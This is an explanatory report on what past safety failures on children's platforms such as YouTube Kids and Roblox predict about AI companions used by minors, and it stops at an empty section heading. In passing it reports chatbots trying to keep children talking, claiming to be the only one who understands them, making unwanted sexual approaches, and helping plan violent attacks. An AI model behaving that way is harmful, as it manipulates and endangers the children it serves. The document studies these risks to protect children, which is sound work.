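# What safety failures on children's platforms predict about AI companions for minors

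## What is being compared, and how can one kind of product predict failures in another?

A generative companion (or "companion") is a chatbot that runs on a language model and that people use for friendship, emotional support, romance or role-play. Some products, such as Character.AI and Replika, are sold for this purpose. Makers of general assistants such as ChatGPT present them as tools for work and study, but these assistants also count as companions when people use them this way. Minors (people under 18) took up both kinds of product within a few years, so the record of what happens to them there is still short.

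Children's platforms have a much longer history than AI companions. The term covers online services aimed at minors and services that very many minors use, such as YouTube Kids and the game platform Roblox. These services have shown children disturbing material and put them in touch with adults who meant them harm, and companies and regulators have repeatedly tried to fix these problems. How well that history predicts failures in AI companions depends on what the products have in common.

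### A feed, a chat and a companion

A feed is a stream of videos or posts ordered by a recommendation system, which is software that chooses what a user sees next, usually by predicting what will hold their attention. The videos and posts come from outside the company that runs the feed. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) that 35% of children had seen harmful content while scrolling their feeds.

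In chat between users, by contrast, one person writes a message and the provider delivers it to another. The most serious danger here is grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually.

With an AI companion, software writes each reply on the spot for a single reader, and there is no second person in the conversation. *The Rise of AI Companions*, an issue brief from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, distinguishes companions from task-oriented chatbots by their enhanced memory, emotional affirmation and conversational intimacy. It describes these features as designed to encourage users to come back and confide.

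| | Feed | Chat between users | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content | Outside uploaders | The users | A language model, following instructions from the provider and sometimes from another user |
| Who selects it | A recommendation system | The sender | Nobody picks from a stock; the model generates a reply to order |
| Who else can see it | Usually any other viewer | The other participants, and often the provider | Normally the provider alone |
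| What the provider optimises for | Predicted attention, such as viewing time | Active users and return visits; in games, spending too | Varies; often long or repeated conversation, or subscriptions |

The bottom row is the least certain, because companies seldom publish their targets and the targets differ between firms. Chatbots have had some outside analysis, however. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, lists flattering the user, human-like design, prolonging conversations and weak ways of ending them among the features associated with emotional harm. It also reports that scholars are beginning to agree that designing for maximum engagement is a problem. An assistant built for office work may have different aims, but a teenager may still confide in it.

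The difference in visibility matters because a parent, a journalist or a researcher can find a disturbing video at its public address, whereas a companion's reply exists in one account. Parents often do not know that the account exists. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) asked children and their parents the same questions in *Talking to machines*, a survey for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Of the parents whose child had used an assistant, 85% knew about it, compared with 43% of those whose child had used a product marketed as a companion.

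### How a reply comes about, and where a provider can step in

A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. When a child sends a message, the provider's software assembles a document containing the provider's standing instructions, a description of the character if there is one, as much of the earlier conversation as fits, and the new message. The model then calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the document, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The child's message and the reply make up one exchange.

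Each step in generating a chatbot's reply involves chance, so two children can type the same sentence and get different answers. No employee reads the reply before the child does, and JCOTS points out that even the developers do not know in advance what a chatbot will answer.

*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by the regulator eSafety, defines a system prompt as a predefined set of instructions that sets a model's behaviour, tone, constraints and role. A provider might write in it that the companion is a cheerful school friend and never discusses sex. This instruction makes some continuations much less probable, but not impossible. Further training of the model, known as fine-tuning, has the same limitation.

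Providers therefore add moderation, which means finding and acting on content or conduct that breaks a service's rules. Software does most of this work, and people do the rest. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that sorts messages, images or videos into categories such as harmful and harmless. It typically gives each item a score, and the provider sets the threshold score that triggers action. A lower threshold catches more harmful material but also produces more false alarms, in which the classifier marks harmless material as harmful.

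Removing a bad upload from a video service protects every later viewer, but removing a companion's reply protects no other child, because the next one will get a newly written reply. Companion services therefore have to check each exchange, whether they check the child's message, the reply, or both. Checking only the message is not enough, because an innocent question can get an unsafe answer. Yet eSafety found that three of the four companion services it questioned in late 2025 left gaps in their checks on replies.

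Age assurance is any method of checking or estimating a user's age. The weakest form relies on an unverified date of birth entered by the user. Stronger forms estimate age from a face or behaviour, or require an identity document. Strict requirements at one service may cause displacement, in which users or offenders move to a less strict service.

### When a past failure carries over

A past failure on a children's platform predicts one in an AI companion only to the extent that the same cause is present in the companion. Similar results are not enough, because they can have different causes. A sexual message from an adult stranger and one from a companion may look alike to a child, but the stranger is a person with a plan. Banning his account stops him, at least for a while, whereas there is no corresponding account to ban when a model generated the message.

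Applying the rule means identifying the conditions the old failure required and checking for each of them in the new product. For example, the disturbing cartoon videos that reached young children through video recommendations depended on outsiders being able to upload videos and being rewarded for imitating characters that children already knew.

Some companion services have user-made characters, which one user writes and offers to others. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes companions that appear as friends, romantic partners or anime figures, some ready-made and some supplied by users. The conditions are largely met here, because outsiders provide the characters and a familiar name is likely to bring an audience. We should therefore expect characters that imitate a children's favourite but behave as the original never would. This prediction is weaker than the one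 for videos, for two reasons. A video uploader could earn advertising money, while popularity may be the only reward for a character's author. The uploader also supplies the finished video, whereas the author supplies a description and perhaps some sample dialogue, so the model and the provider's filters still affect what reaches the child.

The forecast from the cartoon videos does not apply to a companion with one fixed persona written by the provider, because such a product has no uploaders and no competition among imitators. It can still fail badly, but the videos are no reason to expect that.

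Other causes of failure are almost the same in both kinds of product. Children's platforms that accepted a typed date of birth let in children below their minimum age, and chatbots let them in the same way. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of American 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds use them. Herbert and colleagues found that 5% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used an assistant or companion whose terms allow only adults.

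The rule depends on an accurate diagnosis of why products fail. People still disagree about why some of the older failures happened, and companies keep much of how their chatbots work private. The rule also can't predict failures that have no precedent, and a machine that holds conversations may well produce some.

### Unsafe output, reported exposure and injury

Checking a forecast takes evidence, and three quite different things go by the name of evidence that companions are unsafe.

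One is unsafe output in a test. Testers, often adults posing as minors, hold conversations with a product and record the replies. They then compute a failure rate, which is the share of test criteria, replies or whole conversations that they judge unsafe. The unit matters. SickKids cites research in which 8 in 10 consumer chatbots would help a user plan a violent attack. That figure counts products, so it doesn't show how often each product failed or how many children have ever asked for such help. A test can establish that a product is capable of unsafe output under conditions that someone else can repeat.

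Reported exposure is measured by asking children. In the Australian survey, 20% of those who had used an assistant or companion reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The most common kind was controlling behaviour, reported by 13%. This included 8% who said a tool had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, and 5% who said it had suggested it was the only one that really understood them. Harmful advice was reported by 6%. Among teenagers, 7% reported receiving nude or sexual images or taking part in sexual chat, but Herbert and colleagues could not tell whether the teenagers had asked for it.

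*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's media, found a similar rate. In it, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had said or shown something that was not okay or not meant for their age. The agreement is partly luck, because the Australian children answered questions about particular events, while the American children judged for themselves what was not okay. Both figures also cover chatbots in general. Since nearly ten times as many Australian children have used an assistant as have used a marketed companion, the Australian 20% is mostly a finding about assistants.

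Injury means harm to a child: death, self-harm, sexual abuse, or emotional dependence. Emotional dependence means relying on a companion in a way that displaces other support or that the user finds hard to stop. Evidence of injury comes from individual cases seen by clinicians, inquests and courts, and a lawsuit's claims are allegations until a court has assessed them. JCOTS finds growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with emotional harm, but little evidence to establish that it causes this harm across a population.

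In the American survey, 54% of children who used AI every day felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Lonely children may seek out AI, or heavy use may make children lonelier, and Common Sense Media says a single survey cannot establish which. In the same survey, 42% of daily users said they would find a month without AI hard. Some of them would miss a friend and others would miss help with their homework, so the figure doesn't measure emotional dependence.

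A test failure does not mean that a child was injured. Children often don't tell adults about harmful experiences, so a product with no known injuries may still be unsafe. Only a third of the American children who had encountered something inappropriate told a trusted adult about the most recent occasion.

### How many minors use companions

Published estimates run from 8% to 72%, and most of the distance between them comes from what each survey counts as a companion.

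Herbert and colleagues surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 and classified products by how companies market them. They found that 79% of the children had used an AI assistant or companion, and 8% had used a companion, which eSafety scales up to about 200,000 children. Character.AI was the most used companion, at 5%. But 54% of those who had used either kind of product had used one for what eSafety calls companion-type purposes, or roughly 43% of all children in the age group.

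The 43% figure is too high as a measure of companionship because it includes advice about physical health, which a third of users had sought and which is closer to looking something up. A stricter count might include only the 22% of users, or about 17% of all children, who had chatted about their feelings or challenges in their lives. The true share probably lies between 17% and 43%, and even 17% is double the share who have used a marketed companion. A regulator that looked only at apps with "companion" in their advertising would miss most of the children concerned.

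A commercial panel recruited these children through their parents, and some may not have disclosed using companions. Their answers also cover use at any time in the past, while 4% had used a marketed companion in the four weeks before the survey.

The 72% figure is for American teenagers and comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), which also classed 52% of teenagers as regular users. Its definition of AI companions could include ChatGPT or Claude when teenagers used them for personal conversation, as *72% of U.S. teens have used AI companions, study finds* (Perez, 2025) pointed out. The two countries look more alike when the survey question names a product. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports Pew's finding that 9% of American teenagers use Character.AI.

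Surveys that ask what children use chatbots for give results in between. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In March 2026, 37% of the AI users in Common Sense Media's younger sample had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, or about 32% of all the children surveyed. Growth in use between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but the wording of the questions probably explains more, since a child can mention a problem without looking for support.

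British figures vary in the same way. Ofcom found that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 used AI, and that 11% of all children in that age group had used it as a friend or someone to talk to. The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots consider tech to be a ‘friend’* (2026) reported a poll of 11- to 16-year-olds for the telecoms company Vodafone, in which 31% of chatbot users agreed that they would describe a chatbot as like a friend. The poll's figure is higher partly because it leaves out children who do not use chatbots. Children can also agree with that description without having used a chatbot as a friend.

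Use is more common among children who may be more easily hurt. In Australia, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a marketed companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability or diagnosis. Among teenagers, 27% of those who were gay, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse had used one, compared with 8% of those who were heterosexual, though the 27% comes from a sample of only 96. In Britain, Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) found that 16% of vulnerable children who used chatbots did so because they wanted a friend.

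## How did video recommendations lead young children to disturbing content?

In 2017 the BBC and the New York Times reported on YouTube videos that showed characters from children's films and cartoons in violent or sexual scenes. Some of the videos had also appeared on YouTube Kids, a separate app launched in 2015 for children under 13. The episode became known as Elsagate, after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, who often appeared in the videos, as did Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Peppa Pig. The thumbnails, the still images that advertise videos, usually looked harmless.

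These videos reached toddlers through a series of steps, each of which made sense to an uploader or resulted from ordinary software, and no YouTube employee chose them for that audience.

### From a familiar name to the next video

Some uploaders put the names of popular children's characters on disturbing videos. In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) examined thousands of videos by hand and found that disturbing ones used the same popular words in their titles and tags as suitable ones. (Tags are keywords, added by the uploader, that help determine which searches bring up a video.) Among the videos they had gathered through Elsagate search terms and channels, 83% of those with "Spiderman" in the title were disturbing, as were 79% of those with "Peppa". These shares are high because the search terms came from a forum devoted to Elsagate, so they don't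 describe Spider-Man videos in general. Still, the title alone gave parents and software little help in telling disturbing videos from suitable ones.

The recommendation system then treats the copy much as it treats the original. Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children*, describe two kinds of information that such systems combine: how much engagement a video gets, and which videos the same people tend to watch. If a child watches a real Peppa Pig episode and then a counterfeit one, the system records the pair, and the next child who watches the real episode becomes a little more likely to have the counterfeit recommended. The system can do this without checking whether the video suits a child.

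Watch time affects how widely a counterfeit cartoon spreads. YouTube does not publish its formula, but a simple system might multiply the chance that a viewer clicks on a video by the number of minutes the viewer would then watch. If 10% of children click on a calm counting song and watch for three minutes, while 20% click on a counterfeit cartoon with a garish thumbnail and watch for two, the song scores 0.3 and the counterfeit 0.4. The counterfeit ranks higher even though its viewers stop watching sooner. Minutes also count the same whether a child is delighted or too frightened to look away, and a toddler may not know how to stop a video. *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* also raises the possibility that a feed trained on watch time could favour emotionally arousing videos over educational ones.

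Advertising gives uploaders a reason to supply whatever the ranking favours, because more views bring more revenue. Some platforms let them test two thumbnails and keep the more successful one. Wei, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 5,051 videos from 79 YouTube channels built around child performers in *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*. Videos that used emotional bait had a median of 65.6% more views than others on the same channel, while those with product placement had no such advantage. This is an association, and child performers are a different genre from counterfeit cartoons, but an uploader who follows the view counts could easily conclude that emotional bait attracts more views.

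Some of the evidence doesn't fit this account well. Among the videos gathered using Elsagate terms, Papadamou and colleagues found that the suitable ones had substantially more views than the disturbing ones, so shocking content was not the surest way to attract viewers. Perhaps disturbing videos could still make money, since a video that costs little to make can recover its cost with a modest audience. The disturbing videos also had a higher proportion of likes, which the researchers took as a sign that somebody was manipulating the figures to improve the videos' ranking.

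YouTube employees reviewed videos only after publication, if at all. The company relied heavily on users to report disturbing videos, which employees then inspected. But these users were toddlers, who cannot fill in a report, and their parents may have seen only the thumbnail. By default, the YouTube Kids app excluded only videos that already had an age restriction, so a disturbing video that had gone unnoticed on the main site could still appear in the app.

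By May 2019, an average of 942 days after the disturbing videos in the researchers' sample were uploaded, 20.5% of them had gone offline. Nearly 10% of the suitable videos had also gone offline. Both figures include videos that uploaders deleted themselves, so YouTube probably removed fewer than 20.5% of the disturbing videos.

### How likely was a toddler to meet one?

Papadamou and colleagues started with 12,097 videos. Some came from Elsagate terms and channels, some from searches for ordinary cartoons, and the rest were random or popular videos. A program then gathered the top ten recommendations for each video, the recommendations for those, and so on for up to three rounds. This added about 845,000 videos.

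Two of the researchers and one of 76 students labelled each video in a subset of about 5,000. A "suitable" video was appropriate for children aged one to five and likely to interest them. A "disturbing" one targeted toddlers but contained material such as sexual hints, abusive language or frightening scenes. This category was broad and could include both a cartoon character getting an injection and graphic nudity. "Restricted" videos were unsuitable for anyone under 17 and did not target toddlers, and "irrelevant" ones were harmless but meant for older viewers. Agreement between the labellers was moderate, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

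The researchers dropped the videos on which all three labellers disagreed. Of the 4,797 that remained, 929 were disturbing. Most of the disturbing ones came from the Elsagate searches and their recommendations, but even in a random sample of results from the ordinary cartoon searches, 47 of 961 videos, or nearly 5%, were disturbing.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each video's title, tags, thumbnail and details such as length and number of likes, but not on the footage itself. It assigned the right label out of four only 64.0% of the time. When they merged the labels into "appropriate" (suitable or irrelevant) and "inappropriate" (disturbing or restricted), accuracy rose to 84.3%. That was only 12.4 percentage points better than labeling every video appropriate, since 71.9% of the sample was. Across the full collection, the classifier flagged 1.05% of the Elsagate-related videos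 and 0.45% of the other children's videos.

To estimate what a child would encounter, the researchers simulated a toddler who clicks at random. The program searched for a term, opened one of the top ten results, chose one of the recommendations beside it, and continued for ten steps. It did this 100 times for each term. When the researchers used Elsagate terms with the inappropriate words removed, 3.5% of the runs included at least one video that the classifier flagged. With other children's search terms, the share was 1.3%. Papadamou and colleagues kept the 3.5% figure in the 2020 conference version, and others usually quote it, although it comes from the riskier set of searches.

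That figure is probably too low, because the classifier appears to have missed many disturbing videos. The researchers reviewed all 338 videos that it flagged during the walks and found that 84.6%, or about 286, were disturbing. They also reviewed 300 of the 176,619 videos that it passed, and 1.6% of those were disturbing. If that sample was typical, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos. The 1.6% rate is uncertain because it rests on about five videos, but even if the true rate were a third of that, the classifier would have missed more disturbing videos than it caught.

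The simulation clicked on videos at random, whereas real children choose the brightest picture or a character they know. It also left out viewing histories, which shape later recommendations, and daily return visits, which expose children to the risk repeatedly. The study covered only the main YouTube site because YouTube gave researchers no way to collect videos from YouTube Kids.

Records of what children actually watched show much higher numbers, but for a wider category of video. Mostafavi's *Young Kids’ YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads* describes a 2020 analysis of more than 1,600 videos that children aged eight and under in 183 families had watched on the main site. The analysis found that 27% were not age-appropriate and 30% contained at least mild physical violence. Much of this was ordinary material for older viewers, such as videos of people playing the shooting game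 Fortnite.

Even services marketed as children's versions have had trouble keeping such material out. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025), an audit of TikTok's service for children under 13, found that 83% of the content was not directed at children. *Keep It PG or Let It Go?* (de Water, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives examples from YouTube Kids on its preschool setting, including videos about death, stock splits and complex numbers. A video about complex numbers won't harm a three-year-old, but offering it shows that the system has not identified what suits that age, and the makers of Elsagate videos exploited the same weakness.

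### Did the recommendations get worse as a child kept clicking?

The simulated toddlers met most of the flagged videos at the first step, rather than gradually moving towards more extreme videos as in the popular "rabbit hole" account of recommendation systems. Among walks that began with a Peppa Pig search, 2.3% had included a flagged video by the first step and 2.9% had by the end. In the Elsagate collection, inappropriate videos were about five times as likely as appropriate ones to lead to an inappropriate video, but about 97% of their recommendations led to videos the classifier considered appropriate.

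Other studies disagree with one another. Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) of research on YouTube recommendations covers four studies of content unsafe for children. In one, moves from safe to unsafe videos were rare, but moves between unsafe videos were common. In another, the most inappropriate content was ten clicks away. In a third, Stöcker and Preuss treat the promotion of such videos as collateral damage, because reaching children with them is not the system's goal. They particularly blame autoplay, which starts the next video without a click.

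Radesky and colleagues tested the idea on videos for slightly older children. In January 2022, on an unused laptop with no account, they searched YouTube for 12 terms popular with 6- to 11-year-olds, including Minecraft, Roblox and MrBeast. They opened the first result, took a screenshot of the 12 videos recommended at the end, opened one at random, and repeated this until they had 20 screenshots per term. Trained students then rated the 2,880 thumbnails and found creepy, bizarre or disturbing imagery in 44.6%, such as a stuffed animal hanging from a noose, and violence, peril or pranks in 40.6%.

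Those percentages include mild cases; clear cases alone came to 15.3% and 9.7%. A lurid thumbnail may also lead to a tame video. The researchers had expected problematic imagery to become more common over the 20 steps, but neither creepy nor violent imagery did. Only "visual loudness", such as saturated colours and huge shocked faces, increased slightly. They suggest that the starting level may have been too high to rise much, or that choosing videos at random may have hidden an increase that a child who likes horror would have seen. They had considered always clicking on the most eye-catching thumbnail, but so many were eye-catching that they couldn't agree on a rule for choosing one.

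### The home videos

The clearest progression in this literature concerns adult viewers. The Berkman Klein Center's *On YouTube's Digital Playground* (2019) recounts how Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch found it while studying YouTube's influence in Brazil. A New York Times investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, describes their method. A server opened a video, followed YouTube's top recommendations, and repeated this thousands of times to map where the system sent its viewers.

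Recommendations that started from sexually themed videos often led to videos of younger and younger women, then of women posing in children's clothes, and then of partially clothed children, some as young as five or six. Many of the videos of children were family films. One of them, which showed a 10-year-old girl from near Rio de Janeiro and her friend playing in a backyard pool, had 400,000 views.

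A child uploaded the pool video with no bad purpose, and a moderator would have been right to approve it because it broke no rules. The danger arose when the recommendation system grouped it with dozens of similar videos and showed them to people with a sexual interest in children. Some of the videos linked to the children's social media accounts, which gave those people a way to contact them.

A recommendation system can assemble such a collection without any representation of childhood, sex or harm. In one common design, the system gives each viewer and each video a list of numbers. It predicts a viewer's interest in a video by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions match what people watched. If the same few hundred people watch many clips of children in swimwear, those clips end up with similar numbers.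 When several of these people find a new home video, it gets similar numbers too, and the system recommends it to the others.

The numbers have no labels, and the system works without them. It is rewarded equally for correctly predicting what any viewer will watch, including a viewer with a sexual interest in children, so better predictions make the problem worse. Kaiser called the recommendations "disturbingly on point".

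YouTube keeps its design private, so this explanation is inferred from the pattern. The company denied that its system had a rabbit hole effect. When the reporters raised the matter, some of the links between the videos disappeared, and YouTube attributed this to routine adjustments. The researchers wanted YouTube to stop recommending videos of children altogether. YouTube could detect such videos automatically, but it declined because creators depend on recommendations for traffic. It promised to limit recommendations only for videos it judged to put children at risk.

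A ranking can account for suitability if someone designs it to. De Water reordered lists of recommended videos using a classifier and data such as view counts, which raised the share of lists with a suitable video at the top from 14% to as much as 62%. The suitable videos were already in the lists. Unsuitable videos could still reach the top if the classifier confidently labeled them suitable.

### Cartoons made with AI

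Papadamou and colleagues did not expect the problem to end on its own, because there was money to be made and software that could produce videos was arriving. That software has since become cheap and easy to use. Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes Monique Hinton, a YouTuber with more than a million followers, showing them how to make a children's song. Hinton asked ChatGPT for simple lyrics with nonsense words and pasted them into a video generator, which produced an animation of smiling children and animals within minutes.

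People have also used an AI tool to make footage of real murders look like scenes from the animated Minions films, according to 404 Media's *‘Minion Gore’ Videos Use AI to Post Murder to Instagram, TikTok*. The videos got thousands of views before platforms removed them. They did not specifically target children, but the disguise makes them harder to detect, and a child could well mistake one for a cartoon.

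Most of the AI-generated material that reporters have found in children's feeds is strange rather than violent. *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, a 2026 New York Times investigation by Lajka, describes a review of more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. In one, a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. In one 15-minute session after a video from the popular children's channel CoComelon, more than 40% of the clips appeared to contain AI-generated images, though a single session can't represent YouTube as a whole.

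As before, YouTube's response depended on somebody reporting the videos. After Lajka sent it five channels as examples, YouTube stopped all five from earning advertising revenue and from appearing on YouTube Kids. It also removed a video of people chasing animals and injecting them with a syringe, but similar videos stayed up on the same channel. YouTube requires uploaders to disclose realistic AI-generated content, but the rule does not cover animated videos for children. In April 2026, more than 200 organisations and experts called for a ban on low-quality AI videos on YouTube Kids, according to *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026).

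TikTok may have more of this material. *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, from the video-editing company Kapwing, classed 57.4% of TikTok videos aimed at children as AI slop, meaning mass-produced, low-quality AI content. People made these judgements by eye in May 2026, and The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* calls the method transparent but subjective.

None of these counts measures how much of the slop would frighten or harm a child. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) comes closer, with a benchmark of AI-generated videos from real platforms and 26 labels for kinds of risk to children. But the benchmark is meant for testing detection software, so it may not reflect what a typical child sees. There is even less evidence of actual harm. Headlines in 2026 linked violent slop to cognitive decline in children, but The Next Web's *An analysis links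 violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’* traced them to a short essay based on its authors' monitoring of TikTok, with no experiment.

### The causes a companion might share

Rewarding attention is the cause most likely to recur with AI companions. A language model can write whatever keeps a particular child typing, rather than choosing from existing videos. If a provider trains its model on conversation length, or chooses between versions by how often users return, a reply that upsets a child but holds their attention can count as a success. A provider that does neither has removed this cause, though outsiders will find that hard to verify.

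Counterfeits can appear again on companion platforms where users write the characters, and a character's description can mislead even when its author was honest. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI, reports that companion users received unwanted romantic or sexual approaches that contradicted the character's definition, including from characters defined as family members. A parent who approves a companion based on its description, like one who approved a video based on its thumbnail, may not know what the child will encounter.

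Relying on user reports looks like a bigger problem with AI companions. Papadamou and colleagues could label disturbing videos and later check whether they were still available, but outsiders can't do this with a companion's replies in a private account. A child who is fond of the companion also has a reason not to report disturbing replies.

The recommender can rely entirely on who watched what, without processing the content of the videos. This problem applies less to AI companions, because a language model processes the words themselves and a provider can instruct it to avoid a subject. But each home video was harmless on its own, and a check on single replies could similarly miss harm that builds up across a conversation. Grouping viewers by shared tastes has no equivalent in a conversation between one child and one fixed persona, but it could recur on any service that recommends user-made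 characters based on what similar users chose.

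## How did adults use games and chat to reach children?

The home videos on YouTube gave adults with a sexual interest in children something to watch, and sometimes a way to contact the children in them. In online games and chat services, contact between users is part of the product, so an adult and a child who are strangers can meet in a game and start talking without a recommendation system grouping them by what they like.

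Most conversations that begin this way are harmless. The ones that lead to abuse usually involve grooming, which researchers describe as a process with recognisable parts.

### The course of grooming

Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor's Sexual Grooming Model (2020) describes in-person grooming in five stages: selecting a victim, gaining access to the child and isolating them, developing trust, desensitising the child to sexual matters, and maintaining control once abuse has begun. Bloomberg Law's *Roblox Litigation Is a Wake-Up Call on Child Safety in Gaming* describes a similar sequence on online services, where the adult tries to move the conversation to a private channel before asking for images, secrecy or a meeting.

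The adult first selects a child, often one who is easy to reach or has little support. He then gains the child's trust by becoming a friend, and to the child the friendship may be real and valuable. The child becomes isolated by keeping the relationship secret from parents and friends, so nobody else can notice that it is strange. The adult also tests boundaries to learn what the child will accept and whether the child tells anyone. When the conversation turns sexual, it tends to do so gradually, so that no single step seems to the child like the obvious place to stop. Afterwards, affection, shame or threats keep the child from leaving or asking for help.

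By the time an adult sends a plainly sexual message, reporting it may mean the child loses a friend and has to explain a secret. This is one reason services that rely on children to report grooming learn of it late or never. Grooming can lead to crimes such as coercing a child into sending sexual images, sexual extortion and abuse in person, according to Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026).

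Online grooming follows a less fixed order than a list of stages suggests. Black, Wollis and colleagues (2015) analysed chat transcripts of 44 convicted online offenders and found many of the strategies used in grooming in person, but in a different order and with different timing. An offender may raise sex almost at once, or skip most of the trust-building because he wants a single image to use for extortion. Such transcripts often come from stings in which an adult poses as the child, so a real child might go along less readily than they suggest.

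Grooming can also be very fast. The WeProtect Global Alliance, an international body that works against online child sexual abuse, reported in its *Global Threat Assessment* (2023) that conversations on social gaming platforms had turned into high-risk grooming within 19 seconds, and took 45 minutes on average. A parent who checks messages at the weekend, or a moderator who reads a report the next day, would usually be too late in such cases. Slower grooming leaves time to step in, but each day's messages contain less to attract attention.

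### Why a children's game attracts offenders

On Roblox, users play games that other users have made. It is free to join, and the company earns money mainly by selling Robux, a currency that players spend inside the games. Takahashi's *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%* (2026) reports an average of 138 million daily users for the third quarter of 2026, down from 152 million a year earlier. These figures count accounts, and one person can have several, according to Roblox's annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2026). The company's chief executive told shareholders that about 30% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use the platform every day, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026).

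Roblox built its platform for younger children and broadened it later. By the end of January 2026, 45% of its 144 million daily users had gone through an age check. Of those checked, 35% were under 13, 38% were 13 to 17 and 27% were adults, PPC Land reported. That is about 47 million minors' accounts and 17 million adults' accounts. The mix among all users may differ, since people who didn't want to chat had less reason to take the check.

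A game popular with children attracts offenders because so many of its players are children. It also gives an adult an innocent reason to be there. An adult stranger who starts conversations in a school playground stands out, but in a game it is normal to talk to strangers about the game. Parents may also worry less about a service that has a reputation for being made for children. Los Angeles County argues in its suit against Roblox that the company cultivated this reputation while its design choices exposed minors to harm.

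Rachel Hale, a USA Today reporter interviewed in KQED's technology podcast episode *Send Pics?*, attributes the difference between Roblox and other games popular with children to their business models and the way people play them. Minecraft charges for the game up front, so its maker has less to gain from pushing players to interact. Fortnite is free and sells extras, much as Roblox does, but children usually play it in smaller groups, sometimes with existing friends. Roblox players move from game to game among strangers, and the longer they stay, the more likely they are to buy Robux.

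Hale's explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require grooming rates per child or per hour for the three games, and nobody has published those. Roblox could have more cases simply because so many children use it.

### Chat before 2026

Until recently, Roblox relied on the date of birth each user entered to apply its protections for younger children, including the communication limits it began adding in 2024. A child who claimed to be older lost some of those protections, and an adult who claimed to be a child looked like one to other players and to the software.

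Children posing as older users and adults posing as children were both too common to ignore. Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* acknowledges that age checks revealed a younger user base than the birth dates users had typed in, so many children must have been claiming to be older. How many adults were claiming to be children is unknown. Since January 2026, Roblox has required an age check for chat worldwide and has mostly limited chat to people of similar ages.

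A Roblox spokesperson told the games site Aftermath that the company restricted the sharing of personal information, links and images between users in chat, and prohibited sexual conversations. These restrictions probably stopped a good deal of abuse from taking place on Roblox, because it is harder to obtain photographs from a child on a service that doesn't let users send them.

Roblox also had more than one kind of chat, because people who make games on the platform can build their own chat functions into them. In August 2026, the American senators Hawley and Durbin (2026) announced an investigation of the company and asked why its new age checks did not apply to these functions. They also asked for documents on whether the company had applied its text filters and grooming detection to conversations inside such games. Their questions don't establish that it hadn't, but a safeguard on the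 official chat does little for a child who is talking through another one.

### Why a filter that reads single messages misses grooming

The rules listed by the spokesperson all concern what a message contains: a phone number, a link, a picture or a sexual word. Software can check each message for these, which is enough to catch a lone obscene message. But grooming consists mostly of messages that would pass these checks, such as compliments, questions about a child's day and offers of help in a game. Children's friends send the same kinds of messages, so a filter that blocked them would make chat useless.

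A filter loses much of its ability to detect grooming when it treats each message separately. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is grooming, and that a certain kind of friendly question is 1.2 times as common in grooming as in ordinary chat. A filter that flagged every such question would raise more than 8,000 false alarms for every true one. No provider could use such a filter, so the question goes through.

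A system that added up the evidence over a whole conversation could use the same weak signal. If 50 such messages arrived, and each was independent evidence of the same weight, the odds that the conversation was grooming would be multiplied by 1.2 fifty times, or by about 9,100. They would rise from 1 in 10,000 to nearly even. These numbers are invented, and real messages are not independent, since a talkative friend also asks a lot of questions. The evidence would therefore build more slowly in practice, but a filter that scores each message separately can't accumulate it at all.

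The meaning of a message also depends on who sends it. A filter that has only the text, or the text and a false age, can't tell whether "I've missed you" comes from a classmate or a man of 40. In one case Hale describes, the offender sent a 13-year-old girl messages like this whenever she had been silent for more than a few hours, along with declarations of love and sexual material. A filter could have recognised the sexual material, but the affectionate messages, which helped keep her in the conversation, would have looked harmless.

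Even when such a filter catches an explicit message, it tends to do so late, because the adult has often gained the child's trust by then. Blocking the message doesn't end the relationship. Roblox has since built a tool called Sentinel to look for "abnormal chat patterns", in words GamesBeat quotes from the company. By doing so, Roblox effectively admitted that checking messages one at a time was not enough.

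### The move to another app

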